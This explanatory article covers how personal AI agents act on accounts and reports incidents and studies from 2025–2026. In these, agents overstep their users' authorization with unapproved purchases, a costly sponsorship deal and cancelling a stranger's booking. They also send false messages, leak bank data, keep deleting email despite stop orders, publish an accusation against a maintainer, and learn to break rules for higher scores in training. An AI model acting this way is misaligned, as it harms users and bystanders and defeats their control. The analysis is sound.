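# AI Agents That Act on Email, Calendars and Purchases: Why They Cause Harm and Whether Time Will Fix It

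## What are personal AI agents, and how do they act on someone's accounts?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions as well as write text. A personal agent has access to one person's own accounts, such as email, calendar, messaging, shopping or banking. The user can ask it in plain language to reply to a landlord, book a flight or cancel a subscription, and it does so in the user's name. Developers were the first to adopt these agents. Between July and December 2026, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released personal agents, and Google opened an existing one to more subscribers. Since early 2025, users have reported deleted mail, leaked bank balances, unwanted orders and meetings they didn't know about.

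### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a mailbox. The part that can is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and rules and carries out the actions it chooses. Model and harness go through the same few steps over and over:

1. The harness puts together a text for the model: standing instructions, a description of each tool, notes from earlier conversations and the user's request. This text is the context.
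2. The model reads the context and writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured line with the name of a tool and the details to use.
3. The harness carries out the call on the user's account, provided its rules let the call through.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model reads the whole thing again with the new piece at the end.

The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another call.

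Suppose a user types, "Move my dentist appointment to next week, but not in the morning." The model first requests a mailbox search for "dentist". The harness runs the search and returns some subject lines, and the model requests the full text of a confirmation from the clinic. That email adds the appointment time, Thursday at 9:30, and the clinic's email address to the model's context. The model then requests next week's calendar, finds Tuesday and Wednesday free after three o'clock, and writes an email proposing both. The harness sends the email, and the work stops there because the clinic hasn't replied yet.

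A few hours later, the receptionist offers Wednesday at four. The model reads the reply, moves the calendar entry and notifies the user that it has finished. The user doesn't have to be present for these steps. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when something happens in another app and pause if an action needs approval.

In those six tool calls, the model settled several things the user never mentioned. It assumed the appointment was the user's and not that of a child whose reminders go to the same address. It had to decide whether a tentative calendar entry counts as busy. Depending on how it worded the email, it may have let the clinic give away the Thursday slot before anyone had agreed on a new time. A human assistant would have to guess these things too, though one who had worked for the family for a year would have more information.

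Everything the model takes into account must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can handle at once. When a long job is about to fill the window, the harness can use compaction, which replaces the earlier history with a summary so that work can continue, though the model may lose details the summary omits. Memory is a separate store of notes, such as the user's dislike of morning appointments, that the harness keeps between conversations and adds to later contexts.

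### Two ways into an account

An agent can reach the mailbox in this errand through a connector, which links it to the programming interface that a service offers to other software. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, the company's connections use OAuth, a common standard. The user signs in with the account provider, such as Google, and approves specific kinds of access, known as scopes. The provider then gives the agent's software a digital token that covers those scopes, so the software never needs the password.

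The scopes tend to be broad. In October 2026, OpenAI added a connector for Apple's iCloud that lets ChatGPT search and read mail, manage messages and drafts, send email and look up contacts, according to a news item that ran alongside MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). A companion connector reads, schedules and updates calendar events. The dentist errand needs only one email thread, one week of the calendar, one message to one address and a change to one entry. The user has no practical way to grant just that access, because scopes cover kinds of action across a whole account and can rarely be limited to a single correspondent or afternoon. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch page for its personal agent, Meta promises users a choice between an agent that only reads their mail and one that can also send it. That is a real choice, but the dentist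 errand requires both reading and sending, and an agent that can write to the clinic can usually write to anyone else.

Careless design is only part of the reason personal agents get such broad access to accounts. People connect an agent to their accounts before they know what they will ask it to do, and personal agents are marketed as able to handle whatever comes up. The permissions therefore have to cover any task the user might think of later. Asking for consent before each task would keep access narrow, but it would also bring back much of the clicking that people wanted to get rid of.

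The other route is a browser in which the user has already logged in. The agent clicks and types on the page as a person would, so it can use the many websites that offer no usable connector. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) advertises this ability. Suppose the clinic accepts changes only through its patient portal. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves one login for a Dot, as OpenAI calls its agents, and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The same login may also give access to treatment records, unpaid bills and the rest of the family's appointments.

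Companies have tried to keep passwords away from the model. OpenAI says that a Dot can log in through the password manager 1Password without the model seeing the password, and Meta makes a similar promise for Muse. This guards against password leaks but doesn't limit what the agent can do once signed in, because the session gives it the same access either way.

An agent is harder to limit when it uses a browser than when it uses a connector. A connector comes with a list of tools that someone can read and trim, whereas a browser session covers whatever the site offers a logged-in customer, including features the site adds later. The harness can also recognize a connector call to a tool named "send email" and hold it until the user agrees. This is harder in a browser, where a click might open a menu or place an order.

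### Permission and authorization

Permission is what the technical controls on an account let the agent do, while authorization is what the user has allowed it to do, which is often much less. In the dentist errand, the agent has permission to write to anyone, but the user has authorized only an email to the clinic. Suppose the agent, trying to be helpful, also writes to the user's manager to say that Wednesday afternoon is now taken. No control or software has failed, but the agent has overstepped, meaning that it took an action outside the user's authorization, even if the manager doesn't mind.

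An agent can also have less permission than a task requires. If a user asks it to delete old newsletters but the connector only allows reading, the agent gets an error and reports it, so the user finds out at once. Excess permission produces no such signal, and the user may learn of the extra email only when the manager mentions it.

Authorization for the dentist email ends when the errand is done, or sooner if the user writes "never mind, leave it", but the token stays valid until someone disconnects the account.

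The harness usually adds another layer between the model and the account, with rules about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four such settings: always ask, allow reading without asking, allow low-risk actions, and allow all actions. Changing the setting doesn't disconnect the app or revoke any access the provider has already granted, so switching to "always ask" makes the harness interrupt more often but leaves the connector with the same reach. (OpenAI uses "provider authorization" for the technical grant, which is what this section calls a permission.) The American Bazaar's *OpenAI's new AI agent has a 'slow morning'* (2026) reports that users can also write rules for Dots that allow particular actions, block them or require approval for them.

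Rules like these let the harness enforce part of the user's authorization exactly, but only for the kinds of action that someone anticipated. No settings menu has an option for "write to the dentist but don't say why I'm moving the appointment". The model has to infer the rest of the authorization from the request and from what the user has said before, and the user never put much of it into words.

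### The main products in late 2026

OpenClaw is the open-source agent whose example later personal agents followed. People install it themselves and connect it to the accounts they choose. Because anyone can download and run it, nobody has a firm count of its users. When Meta launched a rival in September, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* reported that OpenClaw was popular among developers and programmers, but that agents like it were not yet widely used.

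Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* says that Meta modeled its agent Muse on OpenClaw, and that Muse can reach email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart home apps. Users talk to it in its own app or through WhatsApp. It runs on a computer in Meta's cloud with its own browser and keeps working after the user closes the app. It can pay through Link, a Stripe service that generates a one-time card number for the purchase. Most uses are free.

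Meta launched Muse on Tuesday, September 8, 2026. Axios published *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that day, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower counts Muse downloads from that date. Meta's announcement gives the date only as "today", and an Associated Press story, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), mistakenly puts the launch in August.

Muse is also the only one of these products with much public data on use. On October 21 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, as Veiga reports. This fits Sensor Tower's estimate of 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days, reported in EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Internal data behind The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* showed fewer regular users, with just over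 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million using it in some way. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, relayed the weekly figure on October 1, so it is about three weeks older than the account total and the two aren't directly comparable. Still, many of those accounts probably belong to people who tried Muse and stopped using it, since Sensor Tower put seven-day retention among US users at 30% and estimated that Meta was devoting 39% of its advertising spending to Muse that month. The most useful number for judging harm would be how many users let Muse send mail or spend money, which these figures don't include.

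OpenAI announced Dots on September 29, three weeks after Muse, in *Introducing dots*, which calls them "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps, and users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack or Teams, according to the Japanese edition of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). The first users were mostly on the more expensive plans. On December 2, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

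Grok Bot is aimed more at office work. SpaceXAI released it in beta on August 11, 2026, to paying subscribers of Grok and of the coding tool Cursor. The bots share a computer in the cloud, sign in to the tools and inboxes their users already have, and come back to the user when something needs approval. Version 1.0 followed on November 2 and works in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

Google's Gemini Spark keeps more to the company's own apps, working in the background in Gmail, Docs, Slides and Calendar, according to Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026). *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (Sharma, 2026) reports that in July Google opened it to AI Pro subscribers in the US and to subscribers of the more expensive AI Ultra plan in most of the world, excluding the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria. In mid-October, Begeek found that access was still limited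 by plan and region. There seems to be no public count of users for Dots, Grok Bot or Spark.

Several of these companies now advertise that their agents start work without a request. OpenAI gives the example of a Dot that notices a price drop on a television the user bought some weeks ago, checks the store's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Grok Bot 1.0 can recognize unfinished work and offer to take it on, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). In both examples the agent asks for approval, with good reason. The agent in the dentist example at least had a request to interpret, while an agent that starts an errand itself has even less information about what the user would allow.

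### Errors that take effect first

TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* argues that reliability matters far more for an agent with access to email and payments than for a chatbot that only generates text. When a chatbot gets the day of an appointment wrong, the mistake has no effect unless the user acts on it, and the user is the person most likely to spot it. Users can catch errors just by reading the reply, even when they aren't trying to check it.

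When an agent makes a tool call, the harness carries it out. The model sees the result afterwards, and the user sees it later or not at all. By then, the agent's next calls may have built on a mistake. OpenAI lists sending messages, deleting files, changing security settings and making purchases among the actions that may need extra review, because they can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo. A confirmation prompt asks for the user's approval before an action takes effect, so the user can catch a mistake if they have left the prompts switched on and read them. Without one, an agent can email the clinic the wrong day, and the receptionist may give Thursday's slot to someone else before the user looks in the sent folder.

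## What has gone wrong so far, and how far can the reports be trusted?

Users and journalists have reported four kinds of error by agents since February 2025. Some agents took actions they weren't allowed to take. Some took an allowed kind of action but got the person, item, amount, date or account wrong. Others passed on made-up details, and at least one carried on after its user told it to stop. A single case often involves two of these errors. Most of the losses were small, and most of the reports come from the person affected.

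### Going beyond the request

In February 2025, the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. In under ten minutes, Operator bought a dozen on the grocery service Instacart and paid for delivery, for $31.43 in all. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask users to confirm purchases, but it didn't ask Fowler. The company acknowledged the failure and promised to improve its safeguards, according to *Incident 1028* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

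In another case, an agent acted when its user had only asked a question. *AI Genie in the Wild*, by the security writer Schneier, retells how OpenClaw, while booking gym classes for an Australian named Andrew, found a way to reserve places weeks earlier than the gym meant to allow. Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for a class that week, and he asked whether he could move to the top. To find out, the agent canceled the waitlist place of the person who was first. The gym's booking system didn't check whether users were canceling their own reservations, so the cancellation went through and Andrew moved up to third.

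Both agents did something that would have been fine if the user had approved it. Fowler might well have bought the eggs once he saw the prices. Andrew may not have wanted to push a stranger off the list, but the agent did it before he could object.

The largest sum in any of these cases was a sponsorship fee that nobody paid. In January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Before going to bed, he asked an agent built with Shortwave's product Tasklet to arrange it. By morning, the agent had looked up people connected with the event, texted them, had a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman couldn't pay, and the organizers threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

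The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article on the case, says that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions. But Andrew Lee, Shortwave's founder, said in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Neither article quotes the prompt. If Heyneman told the agent not to spend money, it overstepped. But if he told it to keep costs down and also to get him on stage whatever it took, it had to give up one of the two and chose badly. Some of the fault would then lie with the request, although a competent human assistant would still have called before committing to $31,000.

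Muse's best-known mishap is also hard to classify. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. He told the story in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) and said that he and the buyer had since made amends. Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong.

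Robb had put Muse in charge of selling a keyboard, and anyone who sells one in person has to tell the buyer where to come. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped or had acted on authorization it already had. Muse may have been authorized to share the address, but no reading of "sell my keyboard" would cover the false message at the door.

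A more troubling report on Muse is *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on November 18. It drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done that they hadn't wanted. Many of the posts came from a group where employees flag problems to the team building Muse. One woman wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she was sure she had never given it access to other apps. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had permission by default to read push notifications.

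Reuters then tried to reproduce the result with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone, it read them through notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that Apple provides for people with disabilities. In both cases, it relied on permissions from the initial setup and bypassed the Connector tool that Meta offers for linking apps.

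These tests show that Muse had the access, but not how often it uses that access without being asked, because the testers asked for the messages and the Meta employee had not. Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, and called the examples "isolated incidents". His statement is compatible with the employee's account if she accepted a list of permissions during setup without realizing that notifications include messages from other apps. Muse would then have had permission to read her sister's message, even though she had not authorized it to do so.

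### Wrong recipients and made-up details

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot. Around the beginning of October 2026, the bot posted, under his name, a "monthly financial audit" of his personal money in his company's executive Slack channel. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Mac's screenshots of the post, which listed his checking balance, his card payments and the cost of a home gym he was building. When Mac protested, the bot said it was at fault and offered to delete the post if it was still up.

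The bot could post to Slack, and a monthly spending summary is the sort of thing people connect a bank account for. The fault was where the bot sent the summary, which makes this the clearest misdirected action of the group. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to Mac's agents sharing one cloud computer.

At the end of January 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up the AI agent OpenClaw to send him a news digest at 5:30 every morning. The trouble began when he also gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd, who called the software "half-baked", says it bombarded him and his wife with more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts.

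Some of the internal posts about Muse might describe the same kind of error on a larger scale. One Meta employee used Muse for updates on tides and fishing weather. In early November, its messages also included two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse or discussed banking with it, and he feared the figures belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made, career advice they hadn't asked for and orders they hadn't placed.

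If Muse mixed up two accounts, it leaked a stranger's finances, and Meta's assurance that each agent runs in its own isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer in the cloud) was unreliable. No data leaked if the model made the numbers up, and the employee was alarmed needlessly. Roberts said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning details that a language model invents, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Some of the others may not have been hallucinations. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. The amounts being exact to the cent doesn't settle it, because a model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. Meta is in a much better position to find out, since it runs the machines and could look for another account containing those two figures.

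An agent's invented detail can also lead to an unwanted delivery. In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18. The list had no eggs on it. *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports the exchange from a screenshot that Smith posted. According to the headline, the agent ordered the eggs, but in the screenshot the agent wrote that it put them "in the cart you checked out". If that is right, Smith placed the order himself and could have caught the error at checkout, which Fowler had no chance to do.

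### An agent that kept deleting

Summer Yue directed work at Meta on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. In February 2026, she asked the AI agent OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots. One of the agent's commands had the comment "Nuclear option", followed by a plan to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of emails to keep.

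*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a study of published AI incidents by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), reports that an agent deleted more than 200 emails before its user, Yue, could stop it. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capitals, but it kept issuing commands. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it to shut the process down.

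Yue had tried the same instructions on a small test inbox, where they worked well. By her account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened history left out her order to wait. She called it a "rookie mistake", according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. Compaction could explain why the agent began deleting. It less obviously explains why her stop messages failed over the next three minutes, since they were new and no earlier summary could have dropped them. The lost instruction and the failed stop may well have had separate causes.

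### How an error becomes harm

Agents make many mistakes that hurt nobody. If Heyneman had been awake to read the texts to Switzerland, he could have written back that he had no money for a sponsorship. The study by Wang and colleagues is mainly about what happens after an error, which mattered here at least as much as the error itself.

They started with the two large public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for cases involving agents, checked each candidate against the news reports behind it, and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They grouped these by what had broken down into 12 "failure modes", and an incident can belong to several. The most common is "boundary violation", which is close to overstepping, with 261 incidents, including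 the case of Fowler's eggs.

Four of the modes cover what happens after an error. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected someone or fed into later steps. In 60, people could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect. In 42, somebody tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the matter to a human. The people affected could not undo the action or get it put right in 42 incidents, some of which also belong to the previous group.

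Robb's case depended on the error going unnoticed. The negotiation took up to a day, and he could have written to the buyer at any point if he had known there was one. In a case that Wang and colleagues collected, a user asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on the user's own computer, to tidy a desktop. The user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

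Noticing an error doesn't help if the agent acts too fast for the user to stop it. A coding agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues also rated the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if the user took part in each action, and high if the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or watched. Of the 60 incidents that left no time to intervene, 54 were high-autonomy. We would expect roughly this from the definitions, because a user who takes part in each action usually has time to intervene before the next one.

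Yue noticed at once and had time to act, but she had no stop command that worked from the place where she gave her other commands. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in other cases they collected. People who regained control generally had to do so from outside the conversation with the agent, by going to another device or finding an administrator. In one case, the police had to unplug a smart speaker that was playing music at full volume in an empty apartment.

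Whether someone can undo an agent's action depends on its effects. When Google's coding agent Antigravity was clearing one project's cache, it ran a command that wiped a whole drive partition and skipped the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data mostly failed. A shopper can sometimes return groceries, or the store may refund them, but nobody can take back information once other people have seen it. Grok Bot could delete its post about Mac's finances, but it couldn't make his colleagues forget what they had already read. In Sataua's article, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that the same is true of agents, because a user who cuts off an agent's access still can't take back what it has already seen.

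The harm can also fall on someone who never used the agent. After OpenClaw removed the first person from the gym's waitlist, Andrew asked it to undo the change, and it reported that it couldn't put them back. That person had no way to see what the agent was doing or stop it. Boyd's contacts and the man who traveled to Robb's house late at night for a keyboard were in a similar position. In another case from the collection, a volunteer who maintains an open-source project rejected a piece of code because an AI had written it. The OpenClaw-based coding agent that had submitted it looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

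Wang and colleagues treat harm to outsiders as one way that repair becomes impossible and, in their discussion, as a general consequence of more autonomous agents, but they don't give it its own category. It probably deserves more weight for personal agents. Email, messages and calendar invitations all go to other people, so a mistake in any of them has a good chance of reaching someone who never agreed to deal with an agent.

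The study's central claim is that these outcomes depend on the agent's "configuration" as well as on the model. Configuration means how much the agent does between the points where the user is involved, whether the user is involved before the step that matters, and whether that step can be reversed. The study uses Operator as an example. If Operator had only been able to report prices, it would have answered Fowler's question with a list.

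That much is plainly true, since an agent without purchasing access can't buy eggs. The broader claim, that the same model on the same task fails differently in different setups, is plausible but can't really be tested with this collection. A test would need cases with the same model and task but different setups, which Wang and colleagues propose as a way to evaluate agents in future. They also point out that neither database records whether an approval step existed, how many actions the agent took after the last human input or whether anyone could undo the result. The study therefore has little direct information on what they consider most important.

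The paper's counts also need care because the proportions are very weak evidence about personal agents. The 695 incidents go back to 2016 and include Alexa recordings, companion chatbots and a fatal crash in a Tesla on Autopilot. About two-thirds are low-autonomy. The paper uses a copy of the databases taken on June 17, 2026, before Meta launched Muse and SpaceXAI released Grok Bot, so it does not include the Robb, Mac and Smith cases. Its categories fit those cases well, which is modest evidence for the taxonomy.

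### How good the evidence is

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. Yue's screenshots show that an agent can keep deleting mail despite several orders to stop. It is harder to establish how common these failures are, which products are worse, or why a particular agent did what it did.

Almost all the cases rest on one person's account. The AI Incident Database lists a single report for the Operator purchase, and Fowler wrote it about himself. He and Robb, who said he went into it "like a guinea pig", were both trying out a new product with an audience in mind. People who test products for a living are likely to give an agent more freedom than a cautious user would, and they have a reason to publish when it goes wrong. But OpenAI acknowledged the failure in Fowler's case, and Meta took Robb's account seriously enough to call him. For Boyd, Mac and Smith,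 the public evidence is mostly their own statements or the screenshots they chose to post.

The Reuters investigation is stronger evidence. The employees wrote for colleagues rather than the public, they had little to gain from making their employer's main new product look bad, and outside testers confirmed part of what they reported. But the posts are still a selection, and many come from a group that exists to collect problems, so they are unlikely to describe cases where the agent worked well.

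Selection also works in the other direction. An agent that declines a dinner invitation on the wrong date makes a less interesting story than seventy-two eggs, and the user may never find out about the mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that the public record probably leans toward severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that it rarely includes failures that companies caught internally or that nobody noticed. The reports could therefore exaggerate how dramatic the typical failure is while leaving out most failures.

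Stories also grow as people retell them. Yue's posts, as Willison quotes them, contain no number, only a joke about watching the agent "speedrun deleting your inbox". Wang and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. The New York Times article that The Star reprints describes the agent deleting messages "by the thousands". Wang and colleagues may also exaggerate in calling the deletion irreversible, because the comment in the agent's command was about moving mail to the trash. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover some or all of them.

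The Davos case also changed in the retelling. In the original article, the agent agreed to a sponsorship that Heyneman couldn't afford. CommBox, a software vendor, later titled its blog post about the case *An AI Agent Just Spent $31K Without Approval. Here's What That Means*. A reader who saw only that headline would think Heyneman lost about seven times what he actually paid, which was for attending an event he had wanted to go to anyway.

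Incident databases don't necessarily correct such errors, because they work from the same news reports. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, says Yue lost "hundreds" of emails, which is about right. But the monitor labels the summary and the reasoning for including the case as AI-generated. An incident that appears in three databases and two newspapers may still have only one original source, which in this case is Yue.

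The databases are also far from complete, even for incidents that reached the press. Wang and colleagues compared 20 entries with "agent" in the title from one database with 16 from the other, and only six incidents appeared in both. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over, and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rate was the same in the rest, they missed about 230 incidents, compared with the 695 they included. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the missed incidents affect the counts more than the taxonomy.

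An agent's explanation of its own behavior is the weakest kind of evidence. When Smith asked why he had 72 eggs, the agent first said that it had no good answer and could find no note about choosing four cartons. Then it suggested that it had misread the eggs line on his list. When Smith pointed out that eggs weren't on the list, it said it must have added them for no reason. The agent gave three answers in one short conversation, and each fit what Smith had just told it.

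We should expect this from the way agents work. The model that writes the explanation has the text in its context, which may include a log of earlier tool calls, but it has no separate record of what led it to choose them. When asked for a reason, it produces a plausible one, often with an apology if the user is angry. News stories often quote these apologies as confessions. The Cursor agent that deleted the database later wrote "I violated every principle I was given", which is vivid but of almost no use to an investigator. A log of the agent's actions, with times and exact commands, is much better evidence, which is why Yue's case is more useful than most.

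Human explanations also deserve some caution. Yue's account of compaction comes from an expert who saw the whole history, and it fits the difference between her two inboxes. Lee pointed to conflicting instructions and Roberts to hallucinations, but both have companies that would look worse if those explanations were wrong. They may be right, but their explanations would be easier to accept if readers could check them against Heyneman's prompt or Muse's logs.

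### The missing denominator

These reports can't be used to work out how often agents fail, because the public has no count of either failures or attempts. Suppose a million people each give an agent ten tasks a week. If one task in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there are 100 serious failures a week, and if one in 1,000 does, there are 10,000. Newspapers would probably run a similar handful of stories in either case, so the number of stories barely helps to tell a fairly safe product from a bad one.

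Measuring how often agents cause harm requires knowing how many emails they sent, purchases they made and files they deleted, and how many of those actions users reversed, complained about or said they had never authorized. Download totals don't show how many actions agents attempted. Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI run their agents on their own cloud computers, so they could count at least the actions and the complaints. Probably nobody can do this for OpenClaw, which people install themselves. Roberts's description of the Muse cases as "isolated incidents" is a claim about a rate, and checking it would take figures like these.

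People also compare agents with human employees without giving numbers. Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who lets an agent pay his parking tickets and text his friends, told the New York Times that human employees make mistakes too. That is true, but a fair comparison would need to cover the size of the mistakes as well as their number. An agent that double-books a dinner once a year might be better than the person it replaces, but few human assistants would send 500 messages to their employer's family.

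Researchers can measure how often agents fail by giving them the same tasks many times in a test environment and counting the errors. But the mailboxes in these tests are usually smaller and tidier than real ones, so an agent that does well in testing, as Yue's did on her test inbox, may still fail on a real one.

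## Why do agents go beyond what their users allowed?

Agents overstep mostly because users state very few of the limits they have in mind. A request names a goal, and the agent has to work out which steps the user would accept using only that goal, the tools available to it and the habits it learned in training. In tests that push agents to cross unstated limits, they do so in anywhere from a few percent of runs to nearly all, depending largely on how the researchers built the tasks.

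### What a request leaves out

A request like "sell my keyboard" explicitly authorizes one thing and implicitly authorizes many more. Muse told Matt Robb's buyer that Robb was at the door when he wasn't. Nobody thinks to forbid this in a request, because no human helper would need to be told. People can leave such things unsaid because they share a lot of knowledge about homes, money and embarrassment. A language model has been trained on plenty of text about all three, but it has little information about the user beyond the text in its context.

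*MobileGrail* (2026), a paper on safety checks for agents that operate phones, distinguishes filling in a missing detail from adding an operation. An agent that creates a calendar entry may take the address from a booking confirmation, because the entry needs a location. If the same confirmation contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to an outside address, the user hasn't authorized the agent to follow it. Similarly, a user who says "do what Ella tells you" hasn't authorized a transfer to Ella's bank account.

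This rule settles the easy cases, but many errands need operations that the user never named. The user who wanted a dentist appointment moved didn't mention email, yet the agent couldn't have moved it without sending an email. In practice, the model has to infer which unnamed operations a task implies.

An agent's misjudgments can look like good service. In the experiment behind *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven served the day's stated goals and seven went beyond them. For example, the agent called the airport when nobody had asked it to, and it read the user's bank activity to help budget a trip. Some users would welcome the help with the budget and others would be appalled, and the agent can't tell from the request which kind of user it has.

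In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when limits go unstated. They prepared seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or writing a sales report. One version gave complete instructions. The other six left the goal, the background information or the limits either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and harness, including OpenClaw, for a total of 20,160 runs. They scored completion separately from compliance, which meant keeping to the limits in the complete version.

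With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7%. When the instructions left out the goal, they finished the task in only 13.8% of runs. When the instructions left out the limits, the agents still finished the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to the limits in only 4.7%. When the instructions mentioned the limits ambiguously, the agents kept to them in 46.6% of runs.

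A missing goal is obvious to both the agent and the user because the agent soon gets stuck. Agents seldom asked about limits, probably because they can keep working without them and see no sign that anything is missing. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if every question the agents asked had been fully answered, compliance in the runs without stated limits would have risen only to 9.4%.

The test behind the 4.7% figure was harsher than it looks. The researchers supplied tools that opened protected data or went outside the limits, and held the agents to rules that nobody had told them. A new employee with the same instructions might have broken many of those rules too, but the study has no human comparison. The agents rarely worked out such limits for themselves, though they nearly always followed them when given them in writing. The results also suggest that having access to a tool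 encourages an agent to use it, because a model trying to finish a task will tend to assume that every tool on its list is there to be used.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect in software work. In one scenario, a user asks for a folder to be tidied, and an overeager agent deletes the only copy of some passwords along with the junk. They tested 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the request said what the agent could touch. Removing that statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% with one model, and by 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points with two others. The effect shrank to 2.6 points in a larger set that varied several other features at once, so how much stating the scope helps depends heavily on the task.

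The harness mattered more in that study. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios inside Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source harness that tends to stop and ask whether to continue. Both agents used the same model, so its training alone didn't keep the Claude Code agent within bounds.

### Habits from training

The usual argument is that training agents to complete tasks encourages them to overstep what their users allowed. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens behavior that scores well. If the score depends only on whether the task got done, an agent that oversteps and finishes scores as well as one that finishes without overstepping, and it scores better if overstepping helped it finish.

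*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs using its own capacity and a fixed allowance of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the allowance throughout, but the service would accept requests beyond it, and the extra requests got more real work done.

Shen counted the attempts in which the model broke the limit and so scored higher than any attempt within the rules could. Their share rose from 12.5% of 48 attempts before training to 70.8% after training on the task score alone. The model also got better at the work itself, so a developer who looked only at its output would have seen only improvement.

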